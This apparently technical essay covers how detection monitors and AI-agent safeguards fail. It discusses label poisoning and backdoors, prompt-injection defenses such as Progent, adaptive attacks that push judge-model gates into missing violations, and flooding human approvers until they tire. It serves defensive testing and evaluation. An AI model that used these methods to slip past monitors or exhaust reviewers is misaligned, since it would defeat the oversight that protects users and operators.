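Most monitors are trained on examples that someone has labeled benign or malicious. Operators also use labeled examples to set the threshold and measure error rates. Unlike run-time trust labels, which mark what a monitor may rely on, these class labels determine what it learns to detect. They can be wrong without anyone noticing.

Suppose annotators mistakenly label a random share f of the synthetic clips as real. If p is the chance that a clip is synthetic, a classifier that fits these labels perfectly learns (1 − f)p, the chance that an annotator called the clip synthetic. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor then flags a clip only when p is at least 0.5/(1 − f), which is 0.71 when f is 0.3. When f is more than half, it flags nothing. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of clip, the classifier may learn to accept that kind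 and work normally on everything else.

Wrong labels also distort the test results. Suppose a monitor actually flags 90% of bad uploads and 1% of good ones. If 5% of the test clips labeled good are bad, its measured false-positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 5.5%. An operator who trusted that figure might raise the threshold and let more bad uploads through.

### When 5% of the tuning set is bad

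The platform tunes its threshold on 2,000 clips that it believes are real. It sets the threshold so that 1% of them, or 20 clips, score above it. But 100 of the clips are synthetic. The classifier usually gives synthetic clips higher scores, so nearly all of the top 20 are synthetic. Only the highest-scoring fifth of synthetic clips exceed the resulting threshold, so the monitor catches 20% of bad uploads instead of 90%.

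The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of contamination. It assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that 100 of the day's 10,000 uploads are bad.

| Share of the tuning set that is really bad | Bad uploads caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 99 |
| 1% | 78 | 22 |
| 2% | 49 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 |

An operator could easily mistake this for good news, because false alarms almost disappear. The monitor still flags exactly 1% of the tuning set, as planned.

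Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a bound on the real false-positive rate. Let α be the target rate, n₀ and n₁ the numbers of good and bad items in the tuning set, and F the expected share of those bad items that score at or below the threshold:

$$\text{FPR} \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F)$$

In the example, F is about 0.8 and the bound is almost zero. Bashari and colleagues also found false-positive rates below the target on nine real datasets. If the hidden bad items all have low scores, F is 1 and the bound rises only from 1% to 1.05%. So an adversary who can slip items into the tuning set can raise the threshold a great deal by using high-scoring ones, but can't cause many extra false alarms.

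The effect of bad items in the data used to train the score is less predictable. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that they can push false positives above the target. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) found that common methods for capping false positives usually stayed under the cap despite noisy training labels, but their detection rate fell a lot. Corrections exist, but they need some estimate of how many labels are wrong. In simulations for *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), one correction given only rough limits on the noise could be as overcautious as no correction.

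Bashari and colleagues have a person check the highest-scoring items in the tuning set and remove only those that really are bad. In the example above, checking 50 clips would raise detection from 20% to about 68%, and checking 100 would raise it to about 89%. If an operator instead deleted the top 100 clips without checking them and reset the threshold, and the set had been clean, the real false-positive rate would be about 6%, or nearly 590 false alarms a day.

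Checking random clips is less useful here. Finding no errors in 299 of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, and a 1% error rate is enough to let another 12 bad uploads through each day.

### Benign because the folder said so

*When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) examines where benign labels come from in malware research. It studies memory images, copies of everything in a computer's working memory. One public collection, MalVol-25, has pairs of images from Windows virtual machines, one infected and one a clean control. Its labels come from the folder names, WithVirus and NoVirus.

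The researchers scored each image with fixed rules that add points for signs of malware, such as code injected into another program's memory or a suspicious network connection. The rules contradicted the benign label on all 15 controls in the matched pairs and all 18 in a larger set. The controls averaged 11.7 signs of injection, compared with 10.9 for the infected images.

Chudasama and colleagues define a mismatch rate, μ, for this kind of disagreement. Their rules rate each image low, medium, high or critical, and

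$$\mu = \frac{\text{benign-labeled images that the rules rate high or critical}}{\text{all benign-labeled images}}$$

For the 15 matched controls, μ was between 0.73 and 0.93, because it is unclear how many of three medium ratings belonged to controls. All 15 still received a flag because one warning sign, such as a high rating, a sign of injection or a suspicious network connection, was enough.

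Controls can produce a high mismatch rate without being infected. Security software legitimately injects code into other programs, and the rules may be flagging that. Copying memory while a machine is running can also produce inconsistencies that look suspicious. Or some controls may have been infected. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it describes the labels as unverified rather than wrong.

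Whoever builds a collection of memory copies can tell whether an alarm comes from copying errors, legitimate programs or a real infection. Pausing the machine before copying its memory rules out copying errors. Checking each suspicious piece of code against a list of known-good software shows how much of the alarm comes from legitimate programs. Rebuilding the machine from trusted installation media and copying its memory again tests for a real infection. These checks take little effort while the collection is being built, but much of the information is impossible to recover afterwards.

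A neural network trained on these labels learned very little. It separated an infected image from its control by a useful margin in only 4 of 14 pairs, even though it had trained on all 14.

The same kind of problem produced excellent results on a second collection, CIC-MalMem-2022, which has 58,596 rows, half of them labeled benign. Earlier work reported 99.97% accuracy on it. Chudasama and colleagues found signs of injected code in every benign row. They also found that the average number of shared code libraries (DLLs) per process separated the two classes by itself, with an AUROC of 0.997, even on malware families held out of training. The benign machines were simply busier, with about 49 libraries per process against 38 for malware. Similarly, 93% of the malware rows listed exactly 389 system services, while nearly all the benign rows listed 392 or 395.

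The two classes most likely came from differently configured machines, though the collection doesn't document how they were recorded. A model trained on it would be confident and well calibrated, and would pass any held-out test drawn from the same file, but it might still fail on an infected machine that happened to be busy. The same could happen to the upload monitor if all its real clips came from one brand of phone. A quick check is to test how well the best single feature does alone. If it nearly matches the full model and has no obvious connection to the harm, the model has probably learned how the data was collected.

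### A record for every row

Chudasama and colleagues attach a record to each row so that a training program can act on doubts about the row's label. The table shows the record for one control, which is paired with a machine infected with the WannaCry ransomware. The study uses the first four fields and proposes the last two, which are filled in here for illustration.

| Field | What it records | Example |
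|---|---|---|
| Subtype | The kind of benign example | Ambiguous control |
| Quality flag | Whether the rules contradict the label | Yes |
| Reason | The evidence against the label | High rating, nine signs of injection |
| Eligible for training | Whether strict training may use the row | No |
| Label origin | A folder name, the dataset's description or an analyst | Folder name |
| Verified state | Clean, compromised, disputed or unverified, with the evidence | Unverified |

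A strict training filter rejects any row whose eligibility field is marked "no". On MalVol-25 it would reject all 18 controls, leaving the model with no benign examples. That is inconvenient, but it stops anyone from training a detector on this collection without noticing the problem with its controls. The researchers trained on the flagged controls anyway, and said so with each result.

A builder should send the refused rows to someone who can verify them, rather than drop them. If the rules tend to flag busy machines, dropping every benign row they flag leaves benign examples only from quiet machines, and the finished monitor will probably raise false alarms on busy ones. Only that verification should change a row's state to "clean", because nobody has measured the rules' error rates.

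### Scoring whether a label fits

Writing rules like these takes expert knowledge of the subject. A more general method learns a score for how well each label matches its sample. Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko (2024), in *Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores*, built a tool called LabelTrust that needs only a few examples checked by an expert, between 2 and 35 per class in their tests. It trains a network on pairs of these examples to judge whether both belong to the same class. To check a new sample x with label l, it compares x with each of the k reference examples r for that label and averages the results:

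$$\text{score}(x, l) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{similarity}(x, r_{l,j})$$

The main test used handwritten digits with a backdoor. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and changes their labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer when an image has the mark. With ten reference images per class and a threshold of 0.5, LabelTrust rejected 99.6% of marked images with false labels but also 21% of correctly labeled ones. On color photographs of scenery, it rejected about half of the correct labels.

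High detection rates didn't guarantee that the backdoor was gone. Krauß and colleagues cleaned a set of 60,000 digit images, 5,625 of them poisoned, several times with a growing set of references. The first pass missed nine poisoned images, and the mark triggered the backdoor 3% of the time in a model trained on the remaining data. A later pass missed 37, less than 1% of the poisoned images, and the backdoor worked 51% of the time. The next pass missed 34, and the backdoor worked 21% of the time. These are single runs, so the exact numbers may be partly luck.

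An attacker can game the score, most simply by leaving the labels correct. The attacker puts the mark only on images that already belong to the target class, so the model learns to associate the mark with that class. Every label then matches its image, and LabelTrust rejected only 4.6% of these images during cleaning. Krauß and colleagues suggest catching this attack later, when a marked image makes the finished model give a wrong answer. LabelTrust worked well at that stage.

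The LabelTrust paper doesn't test an attacker who knows about the method. It argues that such an attacker couldn't adapt without access to the expert's reference images or the network. This seems optimistic. Someone who can poison a dataset can usually read it too, and could pick ten images per class and train a similar network. Yao's experiments on image verifiers showed that attackers can manipulate other confidence scores by practicing on rough copies.

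Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 without altering any images. A model trained on these labels misclassified 99.7% of trucks carrying the attacker's trigger as deer. One way to find the false labels is to count how many of each image's 20 nearest neighbors have a different label. In a dog-to-cat version of the attack, this check had an AUROC of 0.546 when the neighbors were found using features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 when the features came from a public model that had not been trained on them. The poisoned model had learned to fit the false labels, which made its features less useful for detecting them.

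Dey and Islam also found that the check with the higher AUROC sometimes left more of the attack intact, by a factor of 2.6 in one case. They recommend judging a label check by retraining the model on the data the check keeps, then attacking the retrained model. The check that worked best against a fixed attack was the first to fail against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### Forty-eight flipped labels

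An attacker who wants the monitor to miss one rare kind of case may need very few false labels. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a network to recognize vehicles from about 9,600 street recordings, of which 84% were cars and about 3% were trucks. Relabeling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data) as cars made the network classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

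Losing every truck can't lower overall accuracy by more than the trucks' share of the test set. If β is that share, then

$$\text{loss of accuracy} \le \beta$$

so for a rare class the loss is always small. Dahme's own figures don't quite fit together, though. If the original network had recognized most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't change. Either the network was already bad at recognizing trucks or it improved on something else. The 48 labels were also about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. The 95.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how powerful such attacks are in general, but the bound doesn't depend on it.

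The upload monitor is an extreme case because a monitor that accepted everything would be 99% accurate. Even the true-positive rate can hide a targeted attack. If one video generator produces 5% of the bad uploads, missing all of them lowers the overall rate by at most five points. Average calibration has a similar weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that confident misses by prompt-injection detectors have little effect on the average because harmless cases far outnumber them.

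Reporting results separately for each class and each known type of bad upload would expose most attacks of this kind, but only if the test labels are right. If the attacker also relabels trucks as cars in the test set, the network's mistakes count as correct answers.

### What a signed dataset proves

One defense is to sign the dataset as soon as the labels are final. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes a system in which the dataset's creator hashes the data and labels and signs the hashes in a manifest. Anyone who trains a model first recomputes the hashes and stops if they don't match the manifest. A public ledger records each manifest, so nobody can replace it later without being noticed.

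Dahme proposes a variant that covers each row separately. It hashes each row's identifier, label and files together, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the Merkle root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. To check one row in a set of 9,600, someone needs only about 14 other hashes, not the whole dataset.

Either method would have caught the 48 flipped labels if the attacker had changed them after signing, but not if a dishonest annotator had entered them that way from the start. A signature on MalVol-25 would prove that the folder names hadn't changed, but changed names weren't the problem with that dataset. Signing a wrong label doesn't correct it, and may make it look more trustworthy than it is.

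Signing still helps with cleanup after someone discovers bad labels. The manifests that Stokes and colleagues describe can link a trained model to its datasets, so the operator can find every model that used the affected dataset. Adding each annotator's identity to the signed rows would let the operator find that person's other labels too. The most useful thing to sign is therefore the whole row record, including who assigned the label and what evidence they had.

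### What totals can't reveal

An outside auditor often sees only summary results, such as how many bad uploads the monitor caught. *Observational Indistinguishability and Integrity Blind Regions in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Workflows* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows which label changes such an auditor can detect. Despite the title, its results on labels don't depend on quantum computing.

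Here are three ways to tamper with the test labels of the upload monitor, without touching the monitor or its decisions.

| Change to the labels | Total bad uploads | Bad uploads flagged | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Relabel one missed bad upload as good | 99 | 90 | 90.9% |
| Swap the labels of a flagged bad upload and an accepted good one | 100 | 89 | 89% |
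| Swap the labels of a flagged bad upload and a flagged good one | 100 | 90 | 90% |

An auditor who sees only the uploads and the monitor's decisions can't detect any of these changes, because only the labels differ. An auditor who also knows the correct number of bad uploads can detect the relabeled miss, and one who knows the correct number of flagged and accepted uploads in each class can also detect the first swap. Counts like these can't reveal the second swap, because the monitor made the same decision on both uploads.

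Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that trusted totals from the same batch exposed 2,792 of 3,600 simulated label changes, including every change that altered the reported result. The other 808 were swaps that left all the totals unchanged, so only a trusted copy of each item's label could expose them.

The undetectable swaps don't make the audit report's headline figure wrong, so an auditor who needs only that figure can ignore them. They matter if anyone uses the individual labels. If a platform suspends accounts based on those labels, each swap would lead it to punish an innocent uploader and clear a guilty one. A monitor retrained on the labels would learn from two wrong examples per swap.

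Auditors without trusted totals can compare a batch statistically with earlier clean ones, but this worked much less well. A rule set to allow false alarms on about 5% of clean batches detected only 343 of 2,700 label changes that altered the result. A looser rule detected 1,183 but raised false alarms on about a quarter of clean batches. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so these rates don't predict how often real tampering would go unnoticed.

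A signature on the label file also doesn't prove that the labels are matched to the right decisions. If the operator pairs today's decisions with last week's correctly signed labels, or shifts the labels by one row, the results are wrong even though the signature is still valid. The signed record has to name the batch and tie each label to a particular item.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also proved that no check can show that labels are original if the same party can rewrite both the labels and everything the auditor compares them with, because that party can replace both with a consistent set from another honest run. The platform could prevent this by giving an outside party the Merkle root of the test labels before the monitor's results are known. The outside party wouldn't need to see the labels, and any later change to them would change the root.

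## Testing the combined monitor against an informed adversary

Testing a monitor on a fixed set of attacks measures only how well it stops those attacks. Suppose the upload platform tests its two signals on 500 bad clips and catches 490. Whoever made those clips knew nothing about the monitor, and the platform probably tuned its thresholds on the same clips. An uploader who knows the design can keep editing a clip until it passes, so the 98% catch rate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would stop that uploader.

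The tester should attack each signal alone and then attack them together, because neither result predicts the other. Suppose the tester gets 60% of bad clips past the pixel classifier and 70% past a soundtrack check. If those searches found every clip that can pass, at most 60% can pass both. The true figure could be much lower, because an edit that fools one check may trigger the other. A joint test is also hard to interpret by itself, because if no clip passes both checks, either the monitor is strong or the search was weak. A weak search is less likely if the same search beat each signal alone.

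### Weak defenses in combination

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether several weak defenses can be combined into a strong one. It assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and its defenses.

One of He et al.'s targets, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colors and one smoothed. It flags the image if the classifier's answers differ too much. The two simplifications should complement each other, since reducing colors removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The designers had reported 99.7% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defense. He et al. fooled every version in the table below on every image they attacked. The table also shows the average size of their edits.

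| What the attack had to fool | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with no defense | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Reduced colors only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, the combination required edits 23% larger than reduced colors alone did. On the photographs, it seems to have required smaller ones. This is odd because an edit that passes the combined detector gets similar answers on all three copies, so it should usually fool the reduced-color copy too. The search against reduced colors alone probably missed some smaller edits. Figures like these show only the smallest edit a search found, and a better search might find a smaller one.

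Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors that weren't designed to work together, and flagged an image if any of them fired. The edit needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but it was still invisible. Images made to fool only the weakest detector fooled the other two just 21% and 18% of the time. A tester who tried only those images would have thought the combination fairly strong, but a search aimed at all three detectors at once defeated it.

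All these defenses used the same pixels as input, and the attacker controlled every pixel. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about combinations that include a signal from another source.

### Signals the adversary cannot write

The main objection to combining signals is that stacked detectors for language models still failed against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). A possible reply is that signals from sources the adversary can't write to would be much harder to defeat.

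*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* gives this reply some support. Its main test used twelve small language models to check payments, four for each of three sources of information. One rule approved a payment only if monitors reading at least two sources approved it. This rule was as safe as the best rule that simply counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. Attackers who aimed directly at the final decision changed none of the 40 decisions for each goal they tried, under either rule.

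The twelve monitors failed a worst-case test whose pass mark the researcher had fixed in advance. One forged source can make every monitor that reads it approve a fraud, so a safe rule must refuse any payment approved only by monitors that read the same source. In the test, one planted note caused so many monitors to block correct payments that the only approvals left came from monitors reading a single source. No rule based on the monitors' votes could tell these payments from frauds. Adding a simple program that compares the payment's fields and can't be influenced by text solved the problem for every attack measured.

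The reply has held up in one setting, where independent records exist and the attacker can forge only one of them. The study also assumes that the original payment request is legitimate.

### A protocol for testing agent defenses

Some newer defenses for AI agents don't try to recognize malicious text. A program outside the model decides which tool calls may run, whatever the model has read. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that researchers have tested these defenses mainly on fixed attacks. They propose a protocol with four parts:

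- The targets are defenses that other researchers can run, such as Progent and CaMeL, on public benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, AgentDojo, has 97 tasks and 629 security cases.
- The adversary knows the policy, can try repeatedly and controls at least one source that the agent reads. It can't change the model's weights or the program that enforces the policy.
- The attacks include spoofed provenance wherever an adversary can influence a trust label. They also include attempts to win a user's approval and to leak data indirectly.
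- The measures are the share of attacks that succeed, the share of tasks the agent still completes, the number of approval requests and the extra computation.

The researchers first tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task, so the adaptive attack targeted that model. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table gives averages over three runs.

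| Application | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, Progent with adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
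| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The banking results are the best evidence for Progent, because attack success fell by nine-tenths while the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks, so attacks may have failed partly because it was doing less. The workspace attacks failed even without a defense, so their failure with Progent doesn't show whether it works.

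The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to comply. An informed adversary could go back to the standard attack, so the 2.6% underestimates the risk. Taking the more successful attack in each application gives an average of 4.8%.

The three runs gave very similar results, but they all used the same hand-written attack on the same eight user tasks per application. Nobody tried spoofed provenance, appeals to the user or indirect leaks, which leaves much of the protocol untested.

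### A guarantee that fails when inputs change

A statistical guarantee can have the same weakness as a fixed attack set. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that uses a judge model to score each action an agent proposes and blocks those that look like violations. Suppose a task has H steps and the builder accepts a chance of at most δ that at least one violation gets through. The builder uses known violations to set a threshold at which the gate misses at most δ/H of them, so the total risk over H steps is at most δ.

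The guarantee assumes that violations in use resemble those in the calibration set. An adversary can break this assumption by changing the text that the judge reads, perhaps by adding a few words to a tool's output, without changing the action itself. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η, the guarantee weakens to

$$\text{risk} \le \min(1,\ \delta + H\eta)$$

A builder who has verified η can restore the original guarantee by calibrating the gate to a stricter target for each step:

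$$\text{target} = \frac{\delta}{H} - \eta$$

With δ = 0.05 and ten steps, the ordinary target is 0.005 per step. If η is 0.002, the bound on total risk rises to 0.05 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.07. Calibrating to 0.003 per step instead brings the bound back to 10 × (0.003 + 0.002) = 0.05. An η of 0.005 or more would leave no room for the gate's own errors.

The stricter target causes more false alarms. Suppose the judge is as good as the upload classifier, which catches 90% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and its scores for violations and for harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width. The gate then has to block about 15% of harmless actions to miss only 0.5% of violations, and about 19% to miss only 0.3%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in ten harmless actions rises from about 80% to 89%.

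A stricter target also requires more data. With n known violations, this kind of calibration can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.005 requires at least 199 violations and a target of 0.003 requires at least 333. This limit probably explains why every judge in Ray's main test had to block everything when the target was 0.05. The test had only 35 violations, and each calibration used about half of them. At a target of 0.10, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

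Verifying η is harder still. A successful attack gives a lower bound on η, but it can't rule out a better attack. When Ray added one fixed phrase to the text the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. Those tests used a fixed threshold rather than a calibrated one, so they don't directly measure η. Even so, a verified margin of 0.002 looks unachievable for judges like these.

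Ray also found that blocking an action can change what the agent does next. In 389 paired runs with and without one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. Replaying recorded attacks can't reveal those 5, so a tester needs to rerun the agent with the monitor in place. In a larger set of runs, the same gate reduced attack success from 4.7% to 0.4%, but blocked 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25% to 18%.

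### Flooding the monitor with false positives

An informed adversary can also try to make a monitor raise too many alarms. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes how attackers can send network traffic that imitates known attacks until the detector loses alerts or analysts can't find the real ones. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could also block legitimate users by making safety filters reject their requests.

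Harmless content that triggers a monitor can be easy to write. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's proposed guard flagged none, so this weakness is avoidable.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what a flood does to a person who approves an agent's actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a bad action is

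$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Suppose the reviewer's capacity C is 25 and an adversary sends 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. If the guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the harmless actions cause 44 reviews and r falls to 0.62, so the malicious action gets through about 40% of the time. If the guard refers only 26%, they cause 13 reviews and the reviewer is still fresh. The adversary would then need about 100 harmless actions to start tiring the reviewer.

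Referring fewer actions means some dangerous ones skip review. Turan counted both these and the dangerous actions that reviewers missed, using a set of deliberately hard cases. The best policy referred 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while referring everything let 57% through. The fatigue curve is an assumption, so these figures show that more review can backfire, but not how much review real people can handle.

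Some evidence of the problem comes from outside simulations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Limits on requests give some protection against an adversary who floods an approver with them, but not enough. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding always worked when there were no limits. It still worked 45% to 60% of the time when the system limited the rate of requests, showed them one at a time and locked out the requester after refusals.

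Using a language model to filter alerts creates another way to miss attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), such a filter reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attack cases that the earlier stage had detected. Operators who add a filter like this should attack it when testing the monitor, as they would any other signal.

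### What to report

Test results should show how the monitor did against each kind of attack and how many cases were tested. *ActiveEvidence* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. Its agent decides which images are worth paying to inspect, and a separate verifier checks the record of those decisions for tampering. One table covers ten kinds of tampering, with 200 cases of each. The verifier detected 96.7% overall, ranging from 94.4% for edits made after the record was sealed to 99.2% for early access to the answers. Another table, shown here in slightly simplified form, also counts the cases that the verifier couldn't resolve.

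| Tampering | Cases | Rejected | Wrongly accepted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers early | 200 | 198 | 1 | 1 |
| Previewing an image without declaring it | 200 | 195 | 3 | 2 |
| Forging a cost and changing an action's score | 200 | 192 | 5 | 3 |
| Omitting a possible action and editing the ledger | 200 | 191 | 6 | 3 |
| Rebuilding the record after it was sealed | 200 | 189 | 7 | 4 |

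The verifier wrongly accepted 22 of the 1,000 records and left 13 unresolved. If an operator lets unresolved records through, 35 get past the verifier instead of 22, a difference that a single detection rate would not show.

Hu and colleagues made fixed changes to valid records, so their results don't show how the verifier would do against someone who adapts to it. They also assume that the adversary can't compromise the component that logs requests or the store that seals the record. Any report should state assumptions like these next to the results.

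A test needs to count false positives separately for ordinary prompts and for harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that high attack-rejection rates can hide serious failures on harmless inputs. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports both counts. On one model, its detector caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless look-alikes. On a different model, it caught 85% of attacks by an informed adversary, so the adversary's knowledge may not be the only reason for the ten-point drop.

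*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and deciding in advance whether to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds that maximum. It also recommends planting known bad cases in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

The report should also specify what happens when a signal is missing, because different responses can have very different consequences. When evidence is missing, the agent in *ActiveEvidence* either stops, meaning it answers with the evidence it already has, or abstains, meaning it gives no answer.

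A report on the upload monitor could use the following template, filled in here with invented results.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Adversary access | Knows both signals and their thresholds, can submit 500 clips and see each verdict, can't change account records |
| Each signal alone | Pixel classifier missed 130 of 200 edited clips; soundtrack check missed 50 of 200 |
| Both signals together | 30 of 200 clips passed both when the edits targeted both |
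| Results by type of attack | 6 of 100 face swaps and 24 of 100 fully synthetic scenes passed both |
| False positives | 20 of 1,000 ordinary real clips and 14 of 200 unusually noisy ones |
| Review load | 260 clips on an ordinary day and 1,260 during a simulated flood, when reviewers caught 17 of 20 planted bad clips |
| Missing signal | A clip with no soundtrack goes to a reviewer and stays offline until someone approves it |
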